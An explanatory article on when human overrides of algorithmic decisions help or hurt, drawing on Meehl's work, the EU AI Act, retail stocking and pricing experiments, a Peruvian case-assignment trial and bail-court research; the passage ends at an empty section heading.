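# Human override of automated decisions: when it helps, when it harms trust and learning, and how it can lead to autonomy

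## What an override is and when it can improve a decision

A human override happens when a person replaces or reverses a decision that an automated system has made or recommended. Banks, hospitals, courts, shops and software firms all use such systems, which range from formulas that add up a few scores to AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks in many steps). Most of these organisations let someone overrule the system, because that person may have information the system lacks and because somebody remains answerable for the result. But people also overrule correct decisions and approve wrong ones, and the organisation pays for their time in both cases. Whether overrides improve decisions depends largely on which cases people use them on. An organisation that records its overrides carefully can also find out which decisions no longer need a person.

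A dental practice's email filter moves suspected junk to a folder that empties itself every night. The receptionist can override the filter by moving a message back to the inbox. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for large language model applications, defines override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output, which includes partial corrections as well as full reversals.

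In escalation, the filter, or a rule built into it, refers a doubtful message to the receptionist before anything happens to it. *LAAF* calls for every escalation path to specify what triggers it, who receives the case and how quickly that person must answer. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which covers software with AI agents at its core, suggests some triggers: the task needs human authority or a judgment about context, the agent behaves unusually, or costs mount up. Routine work continues. A practice could instead choose routine approval, which requires the receptionist to confirm every deletion, whatever its risk. People who face a long run of such requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue.

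A deletion is a supervised decision if it waits for the receptionist's consent, and an autonomous decision if it takes effect without prior consent, even if somebody checks the folder afterwards. The practice could let the filter delete bulk advertising by itself and keep mail from unknown individuals under supervision. Each of these classes of mail is a decision category, and a category graduates when the practice moves it from supervised to autonomous because it has met a set standard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common shorthand for the person's role: "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when watching and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting the aims and reviewing results in bulk.

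### Meehl's broken leg

The best-known case for overrides comes from psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that mostly argues against them. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells its famous example. A table of past behaviour gives a 90 per cent chance that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table and put the chance near zero.

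Meehl accepted that people can spot such exceptions, but warned that they see too many. Every patient is unusual in some respect, so a clinician who is free to set the table aside will keep finding reasons to do it. Meehl proposed checking how often a clinician has been right when he said a patient was different, and following the table if it has the better record in those cases.

Meehl had evidence for his suspicion. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois Parole Board on 21 yes-or-no factors and added up the points. According to Recht, Burgess's sum was right about 86 per cent of the men it marked as unlikely to break parole and 51 per cent of those it marked as likely to. The corresponding figures were 85 and 30 per cent for one prison psychiatrist and 80 and 51 per cent for the other, so neither matched the sum on both counts. Later reviews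 found much the same across many fields. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared mechanical and clinical prediction on 136 questions. The mechanical method was better by about five percentage points or more on 46 per cent of them, the two were close on 48 per cent, and the clinicians were clearly better on under 6 per cent. In a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, statistics did better in 52 per cent of 48 comparisons and clinicians did better in 10 per cent.

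These figures are weaker evidence against overrides than they look. Meehl's contest gives the clinician and the formula the same information, and Recht shows why the formula can then hardly lose. Two people with identical recorded data must get the same prediction. If predictions are judged by their average score, the best prediction for people with the same data depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. (Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, the best prediction is that rate.) A clinician with only the same data can at most equal a formula that has the rates right. The broken leg, however, is a fact outside the table, and it splits the professor's Fridays into two groups that the table had lumped together. The reviews are therefore evidence against overriding on a hunch from shared data, but much weaker evidence against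 overriding on a new fact.

The person still has to weigh the new fact properly. In the mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), someone who does so always adds something, however good the machine becomes. But people may commit correlation neglect, which means treating evidence the machine has already used as if it were new. The receptionist who dislikes a message's odd sender address, and then takes the filter's low score as a second reason for suspicion, has probably counted the address twice. For people who make this mistake, the model has a threshold of machine capability above which the machine does better alone than with their advice. When the person's information overlaps heavily with the machine's, that threshold is no higher than the person's own ability. The result is a theorem about an idealised reviewer, so it gives no estimate of where the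 threshold lies in any real office.

### When an override pays

For a decision with only two possible answers, the condition fits on one line. Let q be the chance that the machine is wrong in a case that the person overrides. Let L1 be the loss that the person avoids by correcting an error, L2 the loss from spoiling a right decision, and c the cost of the review. With probability q the override saves L1, with probability 1 − q it costs L2, and the review costs c either way. The override pays on average when qL1 − (1 − q)L2 − c is above zero, which rearranges to:

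q > (L2 + c) / (L1 + L2)

If the two losses are equal and review takes no time, the right-hand side is one half, so the person has to be right more often than not when disagreeing with the machine. Unequal losses shift this threshold a long way. Suppose a lost message from a patient wastes 20 minutes of the practice's time, a junk message in the inbox wastes one minute, and reading a message to check it also takes one minute. The threshold falls to 2/21, a little under 10 per cent. The receptionist should then rescue a message even though the filter is right about nine in ten messages like it. If the two losses are swapped, the threshold rises to 100 per cent, because even a certain correction would save only the one minute that the review takes.

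Whether overrides improve the results depends on q, the machine's error rate in the overridden cases, which can differ greatly from its overall error rate. Suppose the filter sorts 100 messages and gets 95 right. The receptionist makes four overrides, of which three fix errors and one reverses a right decision. The score rises to 95 + 3 − 1 = 97, and q is 75 per cent. Suppose instead that a colleague reverses ten decisions at random. Only 5 per cent of the filter's decisions are wrong, so on average the reversals fix half an error and spoil nine and a half right decisions, and the score drops to about 86. The colleague's reversals are arbitrary overrides because they follow no stated reason and the colleague would not repeat them in a similar case.

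Review time is easy to underestimate. If the receptionist had to read all 100 messages to find four worth overriding, each override took 25 minutes of reading, while a rescued message saves only 20. The practice lost time even though the score went up. It needs a way to choose which messages someone should open.

Organisations usually allow overrides on one of three grounds. The first is missing context, where the person knows a relevant fact that the system lacks, for example because a patient has phoned to say that she will write from a new address. The second is unusual stakes. A message about a swollen jaw after an extraction, for instance, makes L1 so large that even a small chance of error justifies a human check. The third is low model confidence, where the system gives a low probability that it is right. This helps only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how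 often the system is right, and if somebody has chosen a sensible threshold for handing cases to a person. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) uses the first ground to argue that judges should be able to depart from a rule or algorithm when errors in the data or unusual facts in the case make its recommendation unreliable.

Overrides may also be limited in number, so using one now can mean not having it for a later decision. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who assigns places in transitional housing. The default rule gives each place to the most vulnerable household. The caseworker can instead give it to a household that would benefit more, but only a fixed number of times. The best policy is to override when the gain today is at least as large as the expected value of saving the override for later. With two decisions and one override left,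 that value is the expected gain from overriding the last decision. If overriding it would help half the time, and by 10 points on average when it helped, that value is 5 points, so it is better to save the override than to use it for a gain of 4 today.

In this model, how often a sensible caseworker overrides depends on the spread of the gains rather than their overall size, because doubling every gain also doubles the threshold for overriding. It is better to wait when most gains are modest and a few are enormous, as when a housing place averts an immediate danger, and to override early when gains are all much alike. Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with homelessness records from St. Louis and found that caseworkers overrode more often in favour of scarce housing when recent departures had freed places. Override rates also peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, though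 staffing and intake schedules could explain those peaks. The records show when caseworkers used discretion, but not whether households did better as a result.

### What a count of overrides leaves out

Four well-chosen overrides raised the filter's score from 95 to 97, whereas four random ones would have lowered it to about 91. A manager who sees only the number of overrides cannot tell these cases apart. Setting a target for that number would not help, since anyone can meet it by reversing any decisions at all.

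For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and asks organisations to read individual cases alongside the totals. A very low rate can be more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing at all. It suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This comparison catches a reviewer who approves everything, but misses one who overrides the wrong cases. If the filter made five errors per 100 messages and the reviewer overrode five messages it had sorted correctly, the two rates would match, but only 90 messages would end up sorted correctly, down from 95.

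This worry is realistic. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations, where q is highest. One remedy in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is to plant known faults among the real cases and count how many the reviewer catches. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also proposes that organisations check afterwards whether their reviewers could have changed the outcome.

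For all of this, the organisation needs an override log that records each override, its reason and, where known, its result. The result is often hard to find out. If the receptionist moves a message out of the junk folder, the practice soon learns whether it was junk, but if she leaves it there and it is deleted overnight, the practice may never learn that a patient had written. A log of overrides alone therefore reveals little about the errors that the reviewer let through, so the organisation has to sample separately the decisions that the reviewer left unchanged.

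### Automation bias

Reviewers let many errors through because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output even when it is wrong. It can lead to errors of commission, where the person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In the arithmetic above, this means that reviewers miss overrides that would have improved the result. A receptionist with this bias spends working time reading but leaves the filter's score at 95.

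Automation bias can have a large effect on trained people. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports a 2023 randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this is a share of errors, not of diagnoses, it doesn't show whether the clinicians did better or worse overall with the help. It does suggest that a human check on an AI's reading is much less independent than it appears on an organisation chart.

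Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem grows with use. People are more inclined to agree with a system when they see its answer before forming their own, which psychologists call anchoring. Over time, people who hand a task to a machine also get less practice at it and lose the skill they would need to catch its mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues' work is a position paper, and some of its evidence on AI agents specifically consists of early findings and users' own reports.

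Most trials are not designed to detect how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this change. They define the total effect at any moment as the sum of the immediate effect, which is what the tool does for someone who has never used it before, and the habituation effect, which is what long use adds or takes away. A tool can have a good immediate effect and a bad habituation effect, and a short trial would record only the good one. They also define a skilling effect, the difference between people who lose the tool after long use and people who never had it. This effect is especially important to an organisation that relies on reviewers to take over when a system fails.

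### Override as a right and a legal duty

There are reasons besides accuracy to let a person reverse an automated decision. Recht argues against Meehl that, for the person a decision affects, the result in that one case counts for more than the average. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand human intervention and contest the outcome, without having to show that human reviewers are more accurate than the software. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* treats the objection process as a matter of human status and dignity, and says organisations should verify that a different judge actually re-examines the case.

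The EU's AI Act goes further and requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can override them. Under *Article 14*, published on the European Commission's website, the provider must enable the people overseeing the system, as appropriate and proportionate, to decide not to use it or otherwise "disregard, override or reverse the output of the high-risk AI system". They must also be able to halt it safely with a stop button or similar control. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, meaning that people may end up "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this disproportionate. *Doctrine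 as a Fixed Point* interprets the article as requiring that the human be able to override the system, so a human's presence alone is not enough. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority.

These high-risk rules do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for the obligations tied to Annex I, a list of EU product laws.

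Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, thinks that laws of this type rest on a mistake. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight required. They defer to bad advice, and when they do override, they often make the result worse. Because the policies are built on the assumption that oversight works, they also make faulty algorithms seem legitimate and let vendors and agencies avoid blame for the harm. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, a note on his February 2025 interview with the Financial Times, gives the example of people who review bans on Gmail accounts. They have many cases and little time, and may not be good at making such decisions. Green thinks an agency should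 first have to justify using the algorithm at all, with empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and then submit that justification to public review and approval.

The usual reply to Green is that he has described bad oversight, and that organisations can do it better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) looks for the conditions that make oversight effective in the system's technical design, the individual overseer and their working environment. Mitchell and colleagues share much of Green's diagnosis but propose remedies. They recommend that developers build in deliberate pauses that make people think, and that employers rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and keep their skills in use. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the machine's. *Data Governance for Generative and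 Agentic AI* adds that training should include cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and that nobody's career should suffer for an override that slows the queue.

These measures are sensible, and Green grants that some improvement is possible, but most of them have not yet been shown to work in practice. *LAAF* finds that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have mostly taken place under simulated conditions, and that the mechanisms' success depends on things they cannot guarantee, such as reviewers' capacity and an institution's willingness to accept the burden of an override. On present evidence, Green's demand for proof before adoption is the stronger position. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to catch and reverse errors, but it sets no test of whether they do.

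## Retail stock orders that managers can change

Researchers can put a money value on overrides in retail, which is hard to do in most other fields, because a shop that stocks the wrong part finds out within a year or so that it doesn't sell. One of the most useful measurements comes from a US chain that sells replacement car parts. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) explains why stocking such shops is difficult. Americans can buy hundreds of car models, each with about 30,000 parts, and most parts fit only one model. The industry turns its stock over about once a year. A missing part means a lost sale, because a customer whose car won't start will not wait for a back order.

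The chain gave its merchants, the head-office buyers who decide what each store carries, a tool that flagged parts for removal. The tool predicted demand for each part at each store from data such as local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history, and flagged parts whose predicted demand was too low to justify their shelf space. Merchants could accept the removal or keep the part. They kept more than half of the flagged parts, and the company wanted to know whether they did so because of what they knew or out of pride.

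Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, reported a trial the company ran to measure how the overrides affected profit. If the tool flagged an alternator at 100 stores, for example, the company followed the tool at a random 15 of them, whatever the merchant wanted, and let the merchant's decision stand at the other 85. Where the merchant agreed with the tool, both groups of stores did the same thing, so any systematic difference in profit between them over the next 12 months had to come from the overrides. The trial compared the same part across stores because merchants do not choose at random which parts to keep. Comparing kept parts with removed ones would confuse the value of the merchants' judgment with differences between the parts. The main analysis covered about 4,400 products that the tool had flagged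 at 30 stores or more.

Profit here meant the margin on the units sold, minus the cost of holding the stock, which the company puts at a quarter of what it pays for the part. A part that the chain buys for $40 and sells for $80 costs $10 to hold and earns a $40 margin if it sells. It therefore needs at least a one-in-four chance of a sale to break even, without counting what another product could earn in the same shelf space. A merchant who overrides the tool is betting that the chance of a sale is higher than the tool's forecast implies.

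On average, the merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77 per cent. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent for growth-stage products, meaning those new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products. Most car parts are mature or declining, so the average was negative. In most versions of the analysis, the company lost between two and a half and four times as much per store by ignoring the merchant about a new part as it gained by ignoring the merchant about an older one. A company that abolished all overrides because of the average would therefore lose the most valuable ones, those for new products.

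### Why new products are different

A part that is new to the market has no sales record for a model to learn from. An independent chain also sees little of the early demand, because owners take cars under warranty to the dealership, which orders parts from the original manufacturer, so only the manufacturer sees all of it. The researchers learned from interviews that merchants talk to their suppliers constantly, so they can ask which new parts are selling. The answers give them information the model lacks, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

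A little statistics shows how quickly such a fact should lose its weight. Suppose a forecast based on n months of sales has an error variance of s²/n, so that it gets steadily more reliable, and a supplier's tip has an error variance of t². If the two errors are independent, the most accurate mixture of forecast and tip gives the tip a weight of

(s²/n) / (s²/n + t²)

If the tip is about as reliable as one month of sales, then t² equals s² and the tip's weight is 1/(1 + n). That is half after one month and only 4 per cent after two years. The weight falls because the model has more sales data, even though the supplier is as well informed as before.

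A product's age is a better guide than its sales volume to when a merchant should have a say in the order. An old part that sells once in three years has low sales but a long sales history, which is good evidence that it will keep selling rarely. Merchants did worse than the tool on declining parts, where they may have remembered when the parts sold better.

Kesavan and Kushwaha randomised whether the company applied the merchants' changes, but not which merchants had spoken to a supplier, so the supplier explanation remained a plausible inference. A second experiment provides some of the missing evidence.

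### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to make its stocking decisions. These adjustments increased profitability by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with leaving everything to the algorithm.

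The trial covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Kesavan and colleagues found that, with the merchants' adjustments, the mean squared error of the forecasts for growth products was about 60 per cent lower than without them. For established products, the error was practically the same either way. That is close to what the formula above predicts.

Growth products made up only 3 per cent of the range, however, and the profit from adjustments also depended on gross margin. The tenth of products with the highest margins accounted for two-thirds of the total gain, and the top fifth for 97 per cent. The adjustments lost money on products ranked a little below the middle by margin. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for about 80 per cent of established products, regardless of margin. Most of these changes brought the company no measurable gain, and the figures exclude the merchants' time.

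Kesavan and colleagues also work out when an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. Call the model's error ε and the merchant's adjustment η. The error that remains is ε + η, and its variance is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The second term is the variance that the merchant's adjustments add on their own. The third is negative if the merchant tends to adjust downwards when the model is too high and upwards when it is too low. The adjustments reduce the total variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). In the trial, var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance was about −2,065, so the adjustments reduced the variance by about 1,770.

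A merchant can therefore have real information and still make the forecast worse. Suppose the merchant always knows the direction of the model's error but corrects too much. A correction twice the right size leaves the forecast as far from the truth as before, on the other side, and a correction three times the right size leaves it twice as far.

In the first trial, merchants changed the decision itself, and the result was a loss of 5.77 per cent. In the second, people edited the forecast, and the result was a gain of 4.92 per cent. The form of the override may explain part of the difference, but these two trials cannot show how much, because they also differed in other ways. The first covered only parts that the tool recommended removing, where the merchants' habit of holding on to stock could do the most damage. The second included products going into stores as well as out of them.

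In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies across retail and other industries. They found that human adjustments improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, particularly when they were large, while upward ones were more likely to reduce accuracy.

### Overrides that pass on somebody's wishes

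Downward changes did not help at another American car-parts retailer, because of why managers made them. Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole describe the case in *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* (FM magazine). The company supplies almost half a million different parts, but a typical store has room for about 25,000. A model chooses the parts most likely to sell at each of several thousand stores, and a handful of managers can change its choices.

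In the product category studied, managers overrode the model in about 48 per cent of decisions. They probably should not have done so in 38 per cent of all decisions, which leaves only about 10 per cent where an override was right, or roughly one override in five. In another 10 per cent of decisions, managers did not override the model when they could possibly have improved on it.

Managers were slightly more likely to override orders for new parts and for parts with volatile demand, where their judgment added value. The odds of an override were 10 per cent higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and 5.71 per cent higher for parts with volatile demand than for parts with steady demand. If managers override 48 per cent of the time, raising the odds by 10 per cent brings the rate to only about 50 per cent, so they were far from limiting overrides to the cases that needed them.

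Managers overrode the model about equally often for company-owned and independently owned stores, but they reduced the recommended stock in 37 per cent of overrides for independent stores, compared with 7 per cent for company stores. The managers said that independent owners worried more about cash and saw the model as a ploy to sell them stock. Giving in to these owners made the decisions worse, because the stores often went without parts that would probably have sold.

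Managers overrode the model equally often for both kinds of store, so only the direction of the overrides revealed this. Who owns a shop has little to do with whether the cars nearby need brake pads, so a fivefold difference in downward overrides is hard to explain by knowledge of demand. (The researchers could not assign owners to stores at random, and independent stores may differ in ways that the model misses.)

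A part that sells after ten months is a success for the supplier, but it may be a burden for a small business that paid for it in advance. The owners' objection is about who bears that cost, so a better demand forecast would not resolve it. FM magazine suggests selling on consignment, so that the owner pays only when the part sells. Consignment addresses the objection openly, while an override hides it in what should be an estimate of demand.

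AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), the sponsor's summary of the same research, reports that specialist analysts dedicated to assortment planning made lower-quality decisions than generalists. The summary links the value of human intervention to the ability to collect varied information that the model cannot capture. A specialist who spends all day with the model's own data may have less of that information.

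### Bad overrides from well-motivated managers

Managers still make bad overrides when they have no conflict of interest. A large Chinese pharmacy chain paid its store managers a share of their store's revenue, so they had good reason to price well. Headquarters normally used quantitative tools to help set one price for all stores. From September to December 2018, the chain let the managers of ten stores set their own prices for 48 over-the-counter drugs, within fixed limits. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024), by Iris Wang and her co-authors, compares those drugs before and after the change with similar drugs in the same stores that headquarters still priced.

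For two months the managers did very little. Then they raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by 5.7 per cent on average, and sales volume fell by 7.5 per cent. Together, those changes would reduce revenue by about 2 per cent, but the estimated fall in revenue for the expensive drugs was 28.7 per cent. The treated group had only 71 combinations of drug and store, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

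Wang attributes the mistake to salience bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what is easiest to see. A manager who raises a price immediately sees the bigger margin but doesn't see the customers who go elsewhere. The researchers tested this in the laboratory by asking participants to set prices that would maximise revenue. Participants generally raised prices, and raised them more if they had to click a button to see how sensitive demand was. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied clearance pricing at the fashion chain Zara, where the most visible information also influenced managers' overrides.

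The pharmacists did have useful local knowledge. Managers with few competitors nearby raised prices most, which was the right direction because their customers had fewer alternatives, but they raised them too far. Experience seems to help. *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024), an account of the study from Wang's own institution, Gies College of Business, reports that experienced managers caused no significant loss. Wang recommends training, and perhaps just a label that marks a product as very price-sensitive.

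Managers can also order at the wrong time. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment from the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab, studied store managers who receive automatic recommendations on when to reorder and how much. The managers repeatedly delayed recommended orders and rushed to order when the system recommended none. When they did follow a recommendation to order, they tended to order more than the system suggested.

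Managers' worst deviations from the algorithm's recommendations came where it was most precise. When demand was erratic and the algorithm performed poorly, their judgment could have been valuable, but they were more inclined to follow its recommendations. The researchers call this a compliance trap. They think managers trust themselves on products that look easy and rely on the algorithm for products that look hard. That is the wrong approach for correcting errors, because products that are easy for the manager are usually easy for the algorithm too.

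*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combines two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Its results are somewhat more encouraging than the earlier evidence. Planners made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved, so they noticed its record. The two findings on precision may be compatible, since a planner can notice that a system has improved since last year and still wrongly believe that the easy products need human adjustment. Planners also reacted more strongly to a poor forecast from a system called AI than to an equally poor one from a traditional model, a difference that has nothing to do with the product.

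Some differences between managers may have no good reason. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (2023) examined stock decisions at the LCBO, a Canadian liquor chain where prices follow a fixed markup. Demand, store size, location and other observable features explained less than half of the differences between managers' decisions. The rest could come from local knowledge that no dataset contains, or from habit. If it comes from habit, the changes resemble what the previous section called arbitrary overrides.

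### Taking assignment away from managers in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, recently measured what an organisation can lose when it stops using its managers' knowledge. In 2023 it had a backlog of cases against companies, with legal deadlines approaching. Team leaders had always decided which analyst got which case. The agency built an algorithm to assign the cases instead. It filled each analyst's list to complete as many cases as possible, given each case's expected time and the hours available.

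*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. An algorithm first drew up a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased the control group's lists and asked managers to distribute those cases among the same analysts as they saw fit. Both groups therefore drew on the same pool of work, and the main difference was whether the algorithm or managers matched cases to analysts.

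By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44 per cent of the cases in the managers' group and 38 per cent of those in the algorithm's group. After adjustment for differences between analysts and cases, the gap was about five percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100, so the evidence is only suggestive. The groups did not differ detectably in fines or appeals, so it is unlikely that the managers' analysts were simply rushing.

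The managers seem to have done better by giving hard cases to experienced analysts. In their group, an experienced analyst's case was about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a less experienced analyst's. In the algorithm's group, the difference was 3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the lost productivity was in complex cases. The managers also knew who wrote well and who stayed reliable under pressure, which the agency's data did not record.

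However, the agency's records included years of experience, which the algorithm did not use. The agency also ran the algorithm before hiring 34 of the analysts, so it could not have tailored those lists to the people who would receive them. At least part of the managers' advantage may therefore have come from information the agency could have given the algorithm. The trial also didn't test overrides as such, because managers had no general power to correct the algorithm's lists. Ferreira and Cermeño León point out that giving managers that power might work better than either arrangement. They add that managers in the trial had fewer analysts to place than usual and may have taken more care over each one.

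### Naming the missing fact

A firm could ask a manager who wants to override a model what fact the model lacks and whether the firm could add it.

Suppose a merchant wants to keep an alternator because the manufacturer has mentioned that it tends to fail after three years, and the first cars to use it are now nearly three years old. That reason answers the first question. "I have a feeling about this one" and "the owner doesn't like holding stock" don't, although the second is worth writing down because it reveals a dispute about money. McKinley and colleagues similarly advise planners to step in only when they know about a special event that the system doesn't account for, such as a supplier's strike or a competitor's supply problems.

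The answer to the second question determines whether managers should have to keep making the override. An analyst's experience is a stable fact that an organisation already records, so it makes more sense to add it to the algorithm once than to have managers correct for it every week. Something similar has happened in supermarkets. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covered 19,417 combinations of item and store and found that managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones, and did so more for some products than others, depending on factors such as shelf space and the size of a delivery case. The researchers used this pattern to devise a better automated system.

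Other methods build a person's judgment into the model even when it can't be written as a rule. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* tested Human-Guided Learning, which uses planners' judgments to train the model, and found it more accurate than letting planners adjust the finished forecast. Including people's judgment may also make them more willing to follow the model. In an experiment with a drinks vending-machine business, Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* found that workers were generally reluctant to take the algorithm's advice but more willing once it incorporated their own forecasts. Supplier tips differ each time, so the forecast needs a regular input where merchants can enter them, as in the 2025 trial. An ordinary override is probably better for a strike that may never happen again.

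A manager under pressure from a shop owner can get around this test by inventing a fact about local demand. The test can also reject sound judgment, since a good team leader may know who can handle a difficult case but be unable to give a reason that would satisfy head office. The firm therefore has to check the stated reasons against results, and the car-parts trial offers a way to do this. In a small random share of stores, the firm follows the model even when a manager objects, and records the objection. After a year, it can compare profit with and without the override for each type of reason. If overrides justified by "the supplier says demand is rising" make money on new parts, and those justified by "this has always sold well here" lose money on old ones, the firm can keep new parts under managers' supervision and let the model remove old ones by itself.

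## Bail decisions and child-protection calls, where overrides had opposite results

The car-parts chain could measure what its merchants' overrides cost by ignoring them at a random sample of stores, but a court cannot jail and free people at random to test its judges. Economists have found other ways to measure the effects of overrides in American bail courts and child-protection offices, and the results seem to conflict. In one large city, most bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm's advice. Staff on a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania corrected many of the scores that a software fault had made too low.

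After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a mid-Atlantic city where the law directs judges to release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. The judge receives a report that scores the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, using a points system based on facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. The report recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6, as it is in about 16 per cent of cases. Otherwise it recommends release, usually with regular check-ins.

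The judge can override the recommendation for any reason. The report also contains facts that the scores leave out, such as a full description of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from the pretrial services officer. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which is by video and usually lasts less than five minutes. The study covered 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations overall, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

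### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or face a new arrest, a misconduct rate of 15 per cent. The algorithm would have released a different 80, including some people she sent to jail. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released, so researchers can't calculate the algorithm's misconduct rate directly. Leaving them out of the calculation would bias it, because the judge may have jailed them for reasons that did predict misconduct.

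There is a second complication. A judge may override the algorithm only because she is more lenient than its designers, while agreeing with it about who is riskier than whom. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who commit misconduct. M(algorithm) is the share who would have done so if the court had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest risk scores. Δ is zero for a judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants equally well, positive for one who ranks them worse, and negative for one who ranks them better.

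To estimate M(algorithm), Angelova and colleagues rely on the court's rota. The court sits day and night and judges rotate through the shifts, so it is practically a matter of chance which judge a defendant gets, among people arrested at about the same time. All the judges therefore see a similar mix of defendants. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take every defendant whose risk score is at or below some cutoff, for example everyone the algorithm would release.
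2. For each judge, work out what share of this group the judge released, and what share of those released committed misconduct.
3. Plot these two numbers for all the judges, draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. A judge who released the whole group would leave no outcome unseen, so the line's height there estimates the misconduct rate of the whole group.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate, then compare each judge with it.

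For example, if defendants' misconduct rate is 13 per cent under judges who release 80 per cent of a group and 13.4 per cent under those who release 90 per cent, the line reaches 13.8 per cent at full release. The actual estimate is also 13.8 per cent for the defendants the algorithm would release, who make up a little over 80 per cent of the total, and 14.7 per cent for all defendants.

The method depends on extending these lines correctly. The extensions are short because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. Angelova and colleagues also tried stopping each line at the most lenient judge and assuming the best or worst about the remaining defendants, which changed the main result very little. The result depends mostly on cases being assigned to judges by chance. Without that, the same records would be compatible with anywhere from none to 98 per cent of judges doing worse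 than the algorithm.

### Judges who lost to a simple score

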